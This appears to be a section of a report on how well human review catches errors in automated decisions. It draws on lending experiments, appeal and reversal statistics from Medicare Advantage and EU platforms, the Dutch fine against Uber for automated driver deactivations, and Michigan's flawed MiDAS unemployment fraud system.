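In parallel manual processing, officers don't see the software's result before making their own decision. To measure how much this matters, a researcher would give the same files, some containing known errors, to two randomly chosen groups of officers. Officers in one group would record their decisions, then see the software's results and could change their decisions. Officers in the other group would see the software's results from the start. The researcher would count the errors each group caught and the correct results each group overturned.

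None of the experiments described here did this with loan officers. The European study comes closest. It randomly assigned some professionals to work without advice, but they never saw the model's answer afterwards.

Its results do support hiding the model's output from loan officers when a lender wants to test its software. A lender might suspect, for example, that its model treats women unfairly. If the officers' decisions shift towards men when they see the model's recommendations, as the European professionals' did, comparing their decisions with the model's will make the model look fairer than it is. Officers who don't see the output avoid this problem, but they have their own preferences. The European professionals who worked without advice favoured women, so a comparison with them would have exaggerated the model's bias against women.

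Bankers who did not see the software's advice decided about as accurately as those who did. Independent review is useful for evaluating the software, but it benefits an applicant who wants the right decision only if the reviewer is also accurate.

An officer who has written down an answer may also defend it even when the software is right. This matters less in parallel processing because an adjudicator settles the disagreement. It matters more if the lender has officers record a first opinion on live cases and then make the final decision themselves.

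A large lender could run the missing trial on its own staff. Suppose officers who see the output from the start catch 50% of the errors, and the lender wants to know whether deciding before seeing it raises this to 65%. Each group would need to judge about 170 files containing errors for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each officer handled ten of these files, mixed in with correct ones, the lender would need about 34 officers in total. It should plan for more, because one careless officer could affect the results of ten files.

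### Human and automated underwriting of car loans

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) reports an experiment at a real lender, whereas laboratory experiments involve small sums and invented applicants. The lender, one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States, introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and, for the experiment, randomly assigned each application to the software or a human underwriter. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to some 140,000 loans.

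The software's loans earned a profit of about 29.1%, compared with 26.4% for the human underwriters' loans, a relative improvement of 10.2%. The software's loans were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, which implies a default rate of roughly 22% instead of 23.5%. Some of the extra profit may have come from the software's interest rates, which averaged 0.44 percentage points higher and would not be an improvement for borrowers.

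Human underwriters did especially badly where they had a reason to bend the rules. The lender required an exception and charged a higher rate for loans worth more than 125% of the car's value. Lenders compete for borrowers, so an underwriter who wanted to win a risky one could offer an attractive price on a loan just below that limit. In that range, the software's loans were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years than the underwriters' loans.

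An officer who decides a sampled file again has no deal to win, so the underwriters' record probably underestimates how well she would do. Their difficulty with complicated files is more likely to carry over to her. In the version of *Rise of the Machines* published in *Management Science* in 2025, people and software performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people's results got much worse as loans became riskier and more complex. If an officer and the software disagree about a complicated file, the lender shouldn't assume that the officer is right.

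The 2025 paper by Jansen and colleagues is strong evidence about which procedure served the lender better, but weaker evidence about which judged the same file more accurately. No application went to both the human underwriters and the automated system, so the experiment can't show how often they would have disagreed. It also compares the loans each made, which could involve different kinds of borrowers. If the human underwriters won more of the risky deals just below the limit, their default rate reflects both which borrowers they attracted and how well they judged the files.

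The software's advantage may also depend on stable conditions. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, examined nearly 180,000 car loans made by Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies between 2018 and 2022. These lenders did not assign applications at random, but they automated noticeably more decisions above certain credit scores, such as 720 at Nissan. A borrower with a score of 722 is much like one with 718, so Khoei could use the jump to estimate automation's effect on defaults.

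Khoei found no significant difference in default rates between automated and manual loans made before the pandemic. Among loans made after it began, automated ones were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year, 9.1 points within two years and 14.3 points within three. Human underwriters apparently responded to the crisis by approving smaller loans with shorter terms. Khoei also suggests that they anticipated layoffs in the worst-hit industries and discounted credit scores inflated by payment holidays.

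The direction of the 14.3-point estimate is more convincing than its size. Only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Crossing a credit score threshold changed the underwriting method for about one borrower in 12, and the statistical method attributes the whole change in defaults to those borrowers. A jump of about one percentage point at the threshold therefore becomes an estimate of 14.3 points, and the effect of anything else that changed at the same scores would be magnified equally. Khoei checked whether loan terms changed at the threshold before the pandemic and found no significant difference.

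Her comparison of whole lenders supports the same conclusion. Results at fully automated lenders got worse compared with those at lenders that also used people, mainly among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the value of the car. Jansen and colleagues found that, in normal times, software had its greatest advantage with roughly these same borrowers. The gap in defaults later narrowed, probably because lenders updated their models.

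A lender therefore can't rely on a comparison from a calm year to decide whether to trust its officers or its software in a crisis. It would help to have officers keep reviewing a random sample of applications, because their disagreements with the software appear immediately, while defaults take months or years. If officers suddenly began refusing loans that the software approved, the lender could investigate before borrowers defaulted. Khoei didn't test this, and a rise in refusals could also mean that officers were overreacting to bad news.

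### Explanations for the applicant

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lending in the UK, tested whether explanations help people notice errors in credit decisions. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine being the applicant in five credit decisions. Participants saw each applicant's profile, the algorithm's decision and an explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision. They earned money for correct answers.

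Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data, and others because its logic was poor, such as when it ignored something relevant about the applicant. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation: an overview of all the data available to the algorithm, a list of the factors that mattered most, both, or both plus the exact rule.

The overview of the data led to the best judgements on average. It helped people challenge poor logic, presumably because they could see what the algorithm had failed to use. But it made them worse at spotting incorrect data. Belton and colleagues suggest that an error is harder to find when people have more information to read.

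An applicant whose file wrongly says she earns €1,900 may therefore miss the error if the lender sends her a printout of all the data it holds on her, because the wrong figure may appear among dozens of correct ones. A letter explaining that repayments would take 42% of her monthly income of €1,900 would probably help her more, though the experiment didn't test such a letter.

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident in their ability to judge it, but their judgements were worse on average. They may have checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule and forgotten to ask whether the rule made sense. For example, someone who knows about the 35% limit can see that 42% is above it and conclude that the refusal must be right. A lender that only asks customers whether they find its letters helpful could easily choose the less useful explanation.

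The experiment probably made errors easier to notice than they are in real life. The researchers warned participants that the algorithm could be wrong and told them to treat the profile as true. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports that people in a pre-test judged 87.5% of decisions correctly, although the main experiment used more complex profiles. A refused applicant gets no such warning, has to remember or look up the correct figures, and has to write to the lender instead of clicking a button.

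The researchers counted a decision as correct if it matched a simplified model's prediction, rather than the applicant's observed repayment outcome. The participants were consumers, so the results may not apply to trained reviewers. But a reviewer with a long file and a familiar rule faces the same two difficulties, and a lender could test its review screens the same way.

### Testing the remedies

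Warning reviewers about a flawed model seems to do little by itself. The European professionals followed the generic model as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them about the generic model's bias. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they had been given an explanation of the algorithm and had worked with it for several rounds.

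Training that addresses the reviewer's own bias has slightly better support. HCAMag reports that in the University of Washington study, bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which aims to reveal unconscious preferences. The reduction is modest and may not last, since participants took the test in the same session. It also concerns bias between groups of candidates, so there is no reason to expect that the test would help an officer notice a mistyped income.

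Feedback is another plausible remedy. The European professionals complained that they never found out whether their decisions, or the model's, had turned out well. Repeating the task does not provide that information. A lender that adjudicates disagreements could show officers which of their decisions were wrong, but none of these experiments tested whether this reduces mistakes.

A lender can test its reviewers by planting errors in files, so that it knows the correct answers in advance. The FCA experiment used the same idea to measure how well people judge decisions. For example, the lender could mix 20 altered files into an officer's normal work over a month. If she caught 12, her detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. That is too imprecise to rank individual officers, but the whole team's results would show roughly what share of errors the reviews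 miss.

Some lenders might also hope that planted errors keep reviewers alert, since an officer who rarely finds a real mistake may stop looking. The experiments described here provide no evidence on whether they do. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, because an officer who notices a false income of €19 may still miss a false income of €1,900. The lender must also keep the false decisions from reaching real applicants.

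These studies didn't test whether giving reviewers more time would help. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check 82 test answers graded by a language model, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they focused on borderline grades or on the kinds of answers where they thought the AI was weak. The researchers did not measure how many grading errors participants found, so the more enjoyable method could also have missed more errors.

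Extra time can help only if the reviewer has something useful to do with it. The European professionals said they cared more about being correct than being fast, but their unaided choices were no better than chance. Nothing in the short profiles indicated who would be generous. SNAP reviewers, by contrast, can seek information that isn't in the file. A lender could run a trial that gives some loan officers more time and others permission to telephone applicants and employers, to see which is worth paying for.

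## What appeal and override records show

Unlike experiments, which test reviewers on cases that researchers have chosen, appeal records cover millions of real decisions, but only those that somebody challenged. Institutions usually report the reversal rate, which is the share of challenged decisions that they change on review. The error rate of the original decisions can be far lower or higher, though the two are easy to confuse.

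### Ten appeals in 1,000 denials

Suppose a health insurer issues 1,000 denials, ten patients appeal, and eight of them win. The reversal rate is 80%, but the insurer has learned almost nothing about the 990 denials that nobody appealed. Even if the reviewers decided all ten appeals correctly, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.8%, if the other 990 were all correct, to 99.8%, if they were all wrong.

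The ten appeals are not a random sample of the 1,000 denials, because patients decide whether to appeal, so the 80% reversal rate doesn't show that about 800 of the denials were wrong. A patient who knows that the insurer misread her records is probably more likely to appeal than one whose plan clearly excludes the treatment. Depending on how strong this effect is, insurers with very different error rates could have the same reversal rate.

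| Wrong denials out of 1,000 | Wrongly denied patients who appeal | Correctly denied patients who appeal | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 of 50 (16%) | 2 of 950 (0.2%) | 80% |
| 500 | 8 of 500 (1.6%) | 2 of 500 (0.4%) | 80% |
| 800 | 8 of 800 (1%) | 2 of 200 (1%) | 80% |

Selection can also cause an undercount of wrong denials. Some patients with strong cases may never appeal because they are very ill or don't understand the letter. The insurer would then have issued more than 800 wrong denials.

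New evidence also makes the eight reversals harder to interpret. If six of those patients sent in a test result that the insurer had never seen, only two reversals suggest that it mishandled the information it had. Similarly, if the loan applicant wins her appeal by sending in her payslip, the reversal doesn't suggest that the lender mishandled the information it had. An institution that wants to learn from its appeals should therefore record whether each reversal depended on new evidence.

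The reversal rate is still useful as a warning. If half of the reversals concern one treatment, or the rate doubles after a software update, the insurer knows to check that treatment or update. To learn about the 990 denials, it would have to re-decide a random sample. If it re-decided 100 and found four wrong, its best estimate would be about 40 wrong denials among the 990, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11 to 98.

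### Denied care in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people and some people with disabilities. About 33 million of its members have a Medicare Advantage plan, run by a private insurer. These insurers require prior authorization (approval in advance) for some care.

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million prior authorisation requests in full or in part, or 7.7%, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). KFF, a health policy research organisation, used data that insurers must report to the government. Only 11.5% of the denials were appealed, which left about 3.6 million unchallenged. The insurers overturned 80.7% of the denials they reviewed on appeal, or roughly 380,000, which is 9.3% of all denials.

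Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the data cover only the number of decisions, appeals and outcomes, not how many of the denials were automated. The 80.7% therefore includes an unknown mix of decisions by people and by software.

According to KFF, the reversal rate may be high because insurers denied requests they should have approved, or because the original requests lacked the documents needed to justify the care. The rate also includes partial reversals, such as when an insurer first approves 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions and then allows 12 on appeal.

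The trend in appeals suggests that many unchallenged denials would also be overturned on review. The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and more than eight in ten appeals succeeded every year. If people had appealed only the strongest cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have dropped noticeably, but it didn't. This is weak evidence because the insurers' rules and the mix of treatments changed over the same period.

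Multiplying the share of denials that are appealed by the reversal rate (the share of appeals that overturn the denial) gives the share of all denials overturned on appeal. Programmes can rank quite differently on this measure than on the reversal rate alone.

| Denials | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Share of all denials changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
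| Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| – Ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| – Hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| – Medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, requires prior authorization for far fewer services. Of the three categories, its medical equipment denials have the highest reversal rate on appeal, but the smallest share of all denials changed. Perhaps only people with excellent cases appeal, or perhaps many others with good cases do not. The share of these denials that was automated is also unknown.

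Centene reversed 95.5% of the decisions that people appealed, the highest rate among the large Medicare Advantage insurers. To reverse that many, its reviewers must be using different evidence or standards from the staff or software that made the original decisions. If missing documents are the reason, Centene could spare patients the appeal by asking for the documents before it denies a request.

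### Complaints to online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users contest decisions about their content and accounts through a free internal complaint system. Users have challenged 165 million decisions this way, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

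The latest figures are higher. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, one writer's tally of the platforms' own reports, counts 45.3 million decided complaints for the second half of 2025. The platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of these cases, but the rates varied enormously.

| Service | Complaints decided | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
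| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without their outcomes, so the 39.1% leaves them out.

The rise from 30% to 39.1% may not be a real trend. According to the European Commission, platforms reported in widely differing formats until a common template took effect in July 2025, and the first reports to use it came out in February 2026. The Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* records that platforms and regulators were still discussing data quality and inconsistencies that December.

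The differences between platforms don't show which one moderates best either. YouTube's 9.6% could mean that its original decisions are accurate, that its complaint reviewers rarely change anything, or that it receives many unfounded complaints. The last explanation has some support, since YouTube suspended users about 1.5 million times for manifestly unfounded complaints, over 90% of all such suspensions in Maynard's tally.

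A reversal also doesn't prove that a person looked at the complaint. Article 20(6) of the act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires suitably qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from deciding them by software alone. But an article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the wording allows staff to supervise the process at a high level without examining every complaint. Platforms decide nearly 250,000 complaints a day, which gives them a strong incentive to read it that way.

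Some reversal rates may soon change for reasons unrelated to the quality of moderation. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain their appeals or supply evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Meta, which owns both platforms, has promised to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. The Commission has made the commitments binding and given Meta four months to carry them out, according to its 30 November 2026 notice, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. If users then win more appeals because they can supply missing context, Meta's reversal rate will rise even if its original decisions are no worse.

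### How many of the platforms' decisions were automated

Nobody outside the platforms can tell what share of the 45.3 million complaints concerned automated decisions. Platforms report complaints and their use of automation in separate tables, as Kieran Maynard explains in his guide to the reports, and neither table links the two.

According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2025, and its software acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review. TikTok claims that 97.6% of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct".

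That claim is hard to reconcile with TikTok's complaint figures. If software made 93.8% of the 112 million removals and 2.4% of those were wrong, it made about 2.5 million errors. Yet TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints in the same six months. The two figures probably cover different decisions, since users can also complain about account bans or about TikTok's refusal to remove something they reported. TikTok might also use a stricter definition of an error when it measures its software than when it handles complaints. Either way, the 97.6% or the 46.2% alone would give a misleading idea of how often the software is wrong.

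TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, 152.6 million (87%) of them through automation, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. It reinstated 8.4 million after further review. Even if software had removed all of those, they would make up only 5.5% of automated removals. This percentage is not an error rate, because it leaves out wrongly removed videos whose owners never complained.

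### Disputes that leave the platform

Users who lose an internal complaint, or don't file one, can take the dispute to an independent body. These bodies decided 7,770 disputes in the second half of 2025, and by Maynard's tally, 85.5% went against the platform. He suggests that the cases that reach this stage may be stronger, or that platforms may judge their own decisions too generously.

A third explanation, which may matter more, is that the 85.5% in Maynard's tally may consist largely of disputes in which nobody examined the content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions that this dispute body made between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform never supplied the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. When the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Counting the defaults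 as losses for the platform would raise that figure to 88%.

The 59% figure is also hard to interpret, because the centre does not report how many of the original decisions were automated, and nearly three quarters of the reviewed disputes were about content that a platform had left up after someone reported it. The centre overturned 63% of the decisions to leave content up, 52% of removals and 35% of account suspensions.

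Complaints to platforms can reveal both excessive and insufficient enforcement. If a platform wrongly leaves up a hateful post, the people it targets can object, though they must first notice the post and report it. Lenders get no real equivalent of these objections, because nobody complains about a loan that should have been refused.

Platforms also influence which cases the centre can review. It received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but obtained the content for fewer than 150. The report attributes the gap to platforms being unable or unwilling to supply the content. It gives no evidence that platforms mostly sent cases they expected to win, but if they did, the 35% would understate how often their suspensions were wrong. Either way, readers can infer very little from these cases about the other 4,850 or more.

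A win may not change anything for the user, either, because the centre's decisions aren't binding. Platforms don't consistently report whether they have carried them out.

### Loan officers and credit scores

The bank Luminor does not say in its public notice how many customers ask for a manual review of a loan refusal or how many of those reviews change the decision.

If Luminor published these numbers, its leasing and consumer loan figures would not be directly comparable. Its employees see every negative leasing result, but only the consumer loan refusals that customers challenge. The bank might change 3% of the leasing refusals and 40% of the challenged loan refusals even if its software were equally accurate for both.

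HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) describes what bank staff do before a customer receives a decision they could challenge. HIIG, a German institute that studies the internet and society, interviewed people involved in lending. It found that the software mostly follows fixed if-then rules and that modern AI is still uncommon in credit checks. The software typically marks an application green for approval, red for refusal, or yellow for review by a risk analyst, who examines the finances and makes the final decision.

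Front-desk staff take the application, advise the customer and help prevent input errors. They can see the credit score but have no authority to change a clear result, except in unusual cases that need an individual solution. One business adviser recalled parents on parental leave who he never thought could get a mortgage. They got a second look only because he asked a caseworker, who told him to process the application manually.

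The traffic light affects what counts as an override. An analyst who approves a yellow application isn't overriding the software, because the software hasn't made a decision. A bank that counted these approvals as overrides would appear to correct its software constantly. The applicant whose income appears as €1,900 would probably get a red light, since her repayments would be well above the limit. The analysts would then never see her file, so her best chance is that a front-desk employee notices the wrong figure.

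HIIG also found that some employees didn't know whether their bank used fixed rules or AI. It warns that these employees may accept recommendations uncritically or question them too much. The study describes who can depart from the software's result, but it doesn't measure how often they do so or whether the resulting loans perform well.

A lender can measure whether its officers' overrides improve on the score if it analyses approvals and refusals separately. Suppose officers approve 100 applicants whom the score would have refused, and 12 of them default. If the model predicted that 25 would default, the officers seem to have picked the better risks in that group, even if only 4% of ordinary borrowers default. The model's prediction may be unreliable for people the lender normally turns away, so a small group of randomly approved applicants with similar scores would provide a better benchmark.

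Because refused applicants have no repayment record, the lender can use this comparison to find overrides that were too generous but not those that were too strict.

The reason for each override also matters. An officer may override the model because of information it lacks, such as a new employment contract, or may only be bypassing it to win a deal, as the human underwriters in Jansen and colleagues' car loan study apparently did.

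### A reviewer who changes almost nothing

Suppose an officer reviews 1,000 of the software's decisions in a month and overrides five. Her manager can't tell from this 0.5% override rate whether the software made only five mistakes and she caught them all, or it made 50 and she caught only five because she had too little time or had stopped looking. The second possibility is the concern in cases such as the US insurer Cigna's bulk denials.

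Blind review of a random sample can distinguish an officer who caught every mistake from one who missed many. The lender takes 100 of the 995 decisions that the officer confirmed, removes both the software's result and hers, and gives the files to a second officer. A third person settles any disagreements between the two officers. If the first officer caught every mistake, the review should find no errors in the sample. If she missed 45, the sample should contain four or five, with about a 1% chance of containing none.

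This assumes that the second officer and the adjudicator find every error. If they find only half, the chance of seeing none rises to about 10%, and the lender would need about 200 files to bring it back to 1%. They will also miss most wrong figures in the files unless they check those figures with the applicants.

A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because an officer may be attentively correcting bad software or distrusting good software. The European bankers and recruiters who often went against their models' recommendations would have earned more by following them. A lender that sets a minimum override rate to prevent rubber-stamping could therefore make its decisions worse, because an officer who is short of the target has a reason to change correct decisions.

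## Cases in which the human check was missing or nominal

A low override rate doesn't show whether a reviewer is checking anything, but courts and regulators can demand better evidence, such as whom the reviewer contacted before deciding. European authorities asked for such evidence about Uber's decisions to block drivers. Michigan had people reconsider more than 60,000 findings of unemployment fraud that its software had made or started.

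### Uber's deactivated drivers

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority announced a fine of €824.99 million against Uber for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber temporarily suspended drivers when its systems flagged suspected fraud, such as taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. Drivers could also lose their accounts because of low customer ratings.

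The French data protection regulator, CNIL, took part in the Uber case. According to its statement, *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied to these decisions. The authority also found that Uber hadn't properly told drivers about the automated decisions.

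Uber's drivers are workers, so a deactivated driver immediately stops earning through Uber. If a reviewer restores his account a week later, he has still lost a week's income, whereas an applicant who is refused a loan can try another bank and is no worse off in the meantime. A person therefore needs to check a deactivation before it takes effect. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, also argued that a human being should have looked at the decisions first.

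The case began in 2020, when a French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and it fined Uber six years after the complaint. Drivers without an organisation's support might never have got that far. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents of the Netherlands didn't know they had a right to human intervention.

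### What Uber disputes

Uber says that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. This is compatible with the authority's findings on fraud, which concern only temporary deactivations. But the authority also says that software sometimes permanently removed drivers with low ratings, which conflicts with Uber's statement to Reuters that it had never automated a permanent deactivation.

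DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. That would imply that it once did, but the wording is the newspaper's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence against Uber's denial. In a statement quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026), Uber says the authority examined policies that the company discontinued years ago. The authority says the conduct took place between 2018 and 2022 and agrees that Uber has stopped it.

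Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because, by its count, only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That count covers one year of a longer period and leaves out every suspension for suspected fraud, so dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, overstates the amount per affected driver. The authority hasn't published its own total. It based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and PPC Land estimates that the fine is about 1.85% of that turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%.

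Uber has appealed, according to *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, a note by the law firm Mills & Reeve (4 November 2026). The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that neither side has published the full decision, so outsiders can't yet judge who is right about the permanent deactivations.

In the authority's view, Uber broke the law by leaving the decision to software, and it would have done so even if every suspicion had been correct. The fine therefore doesn't establish how many of the suspended drivers had cheated. It also doesn't compensate anyone, so PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers seek their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

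### The review team in Kraków

In an earlier case about Uber, the human reviewers did exist. Drivers had gone to court over the data behind their deactivations, and Uber argued that a risk team in Kraków manually investigated each case after a signal of possible fraud. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this argument in April 2023. WageIndicator's summary *Uber / Drivers* reports that Uber hadn't shown that the investigations were much more than a symbolic act. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and talked to him before deciding whether to make it permanent.

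Whether the reviewer contacted the driver is worth checking. If a driver covers 14 kilometres on a trip that is normally 9, the route log shows the same detour whether he was padding the fare or avoiding a closed bridge. A reviewer who sees only the log and the software's warning has little reason to disagree with the warning, but she could settle the matter with one call to the driver.

A company that relies on its reviewers to satisfy the law needs to be able to show what they do. Uber could have strengthened its case with a simple record of how many warnings the team received, how many drivers it contacted and how many it cleared. The team may have worked more carefully than Uber proved.

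The court ordered Uber to give the drivers the personal data behind the decisions so they could check its accuracy. It also ruled that trade secrets did not justify withholding information relevant to explaining an algorithmic decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### How Michigan's software found fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency opened the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to claimants in October 2013. To find people who had claimed unemployment benefits for weeks in which they had worked, the software compared claimants' applications with employers' records and flagged discrepancies.

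The comparison had a serious flaw. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, at an early stage of the claimants' lawsuit, described the system as spreading a person's quarterly income evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for six weeks, loses her job, claims benefits for the remaining seven weeks and truthfully reports no income for them. The software divides her $7,800 by 13 and calculates that she earned $600 in each of those seven weeks.

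MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire to return within ten days. Certain answers led to an automatic finding of fraud. Failing to reply did too, according to *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a 2023 federal appeals court ruling. If the claimant didn't protest within 30 days, the finding became final. The state could then demand repayment, impose penalties, intercept tax refunds and garnish wages.

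*Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), an earlier ruling in the same litigation, explains that a person could handle one or more of the steps between the flag and the collection of the money. In tens of thousands of cases, the software made the finding alone. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged it had failed to have anyone double-check the computer's conclusions.

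Claimants had a right to human review on request. They could ask the agency for a new decision, then appeal to an administrative law judge, a state commission and the courts. These formal rights were more generous than what most lenders offer, but they didn't prevent the errors because few people used them.

The agency also had little financial reason to look for errors. Its penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017), which links the growth to MiDAS and the penalties that followed its fraud findings.

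In August 2015, the agency stopped making automatic fraud findings and began requiring trained staff to review every potential fraud case. Claimants sued, and Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, requested an inquiry. The Associated Press (2017) reported the initial result, based on 22,427 cases. According to Levin, the state had found that 93% of the findings made by software alone were wrong.

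### The state's second look

Michigan finished its review of unemployment fraud determinations in August 2017. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for findings that software made alone and those it referred to an investigator.

| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
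|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

Nobody had appealed any of these 62,784 findings, so the results cover the cases that appeal records leave out. Appeals had resolved another 4,955 fraud findings from the same period, or about 7% of the combined total. Review overturned seven in ten of the unappealed findings, so the small number of appeals was not a sign of accuracy.

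The agency explained that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. So although the agency withdrew 85% of the fraud findings, the share of people it had paid correctly was much lower.

Some reversals also reflect missing evidence. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) covers 14,454 findings with some staff involvement, of which the agency had reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed this practice, so the agency reversed the finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often didn't do. Some of these claimants may have worked while claiming benefits, but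 the agency could no longer prove it. Lack of proof is a good reason to withdraw a fraud accusation, but it doesn't show that the accusation was false.

The error rates in the table, 85% without an investigator and 44% with one, may differ for reasons other than the investigator's work. The software didn't refer cases at random, so the investigators may have received stronger ones. The review also wasn't blind, because every file already contained a finding of fraud. Staff who knew that the programme was in disgrace may have been readier to reverse doubtful cases.

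### Refunds and lawsuits in Michigan

The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Most people whose findings it reversed probably got nothing back. In the interim figures, 13% of the reversals led to a refund, and those refunds totaled $722,093, or about $800 each. In many of the other cases, the state had never collected the penalty. Democrats in the state legislature objected that the refunds did not cover late payment penalties and court costs that families had incurred because of the accusations.

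Compensation took much longer. In January 2024, about a decade after the accusations, a state court approved a $20 million settlement. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced that payments would begin within weeks. More than 3,000 people share the money, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, from the claimants' lawyers at Pitt Law PC. That is an average of less than $6,700 each before legal fees.

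Claimants had less success in federal court against the individual officials. In the 2023 ruling, the appeals court held that two agency supervisors were immune from the claims of the four remaining plaintiffs, because no clearly established law had forbidden what they did. The court didn't decide whether the questionnaires and notices violated the constitution. The availability of human review helped the supervisors' defence even though hardly anyone used it, because the court gave weight to the notices and the chance to appeal that these four had received before the state took any money from them.

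### Which errors a second decision would have caught

If Michigan had used parallel manual processing from the start, an employee would have processed a sample of files without seeing the software's findings. She would still have missed most of the errors if she had followed the same instructions as the software. The interim report gives the reason for each group of reversals, so the number she would have missed can be estimated.

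| Why the agency reversed the finding | Share of reversals | Caught by a person with the same file and instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| It had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | No, because averaging was the agency's practice |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% | No, because it wasn't in the file |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | Only if she worked from the updated file |
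| There was no overpayment | 5% | Probably |
| The state's hearing system returned the case | 0.5% | Unclear |

By this estimate, she would have caught about one in 20 of the 6,872 errors, or about 340. The estimate has some basis in fact, because staff had been involved in all of these cases, though perhaps only slightly in some, and the averaging still went through. An employee who believes that averaging is the correct method will divide $7,800 by 13 just as the software did, and the agency will record that the two results agree.

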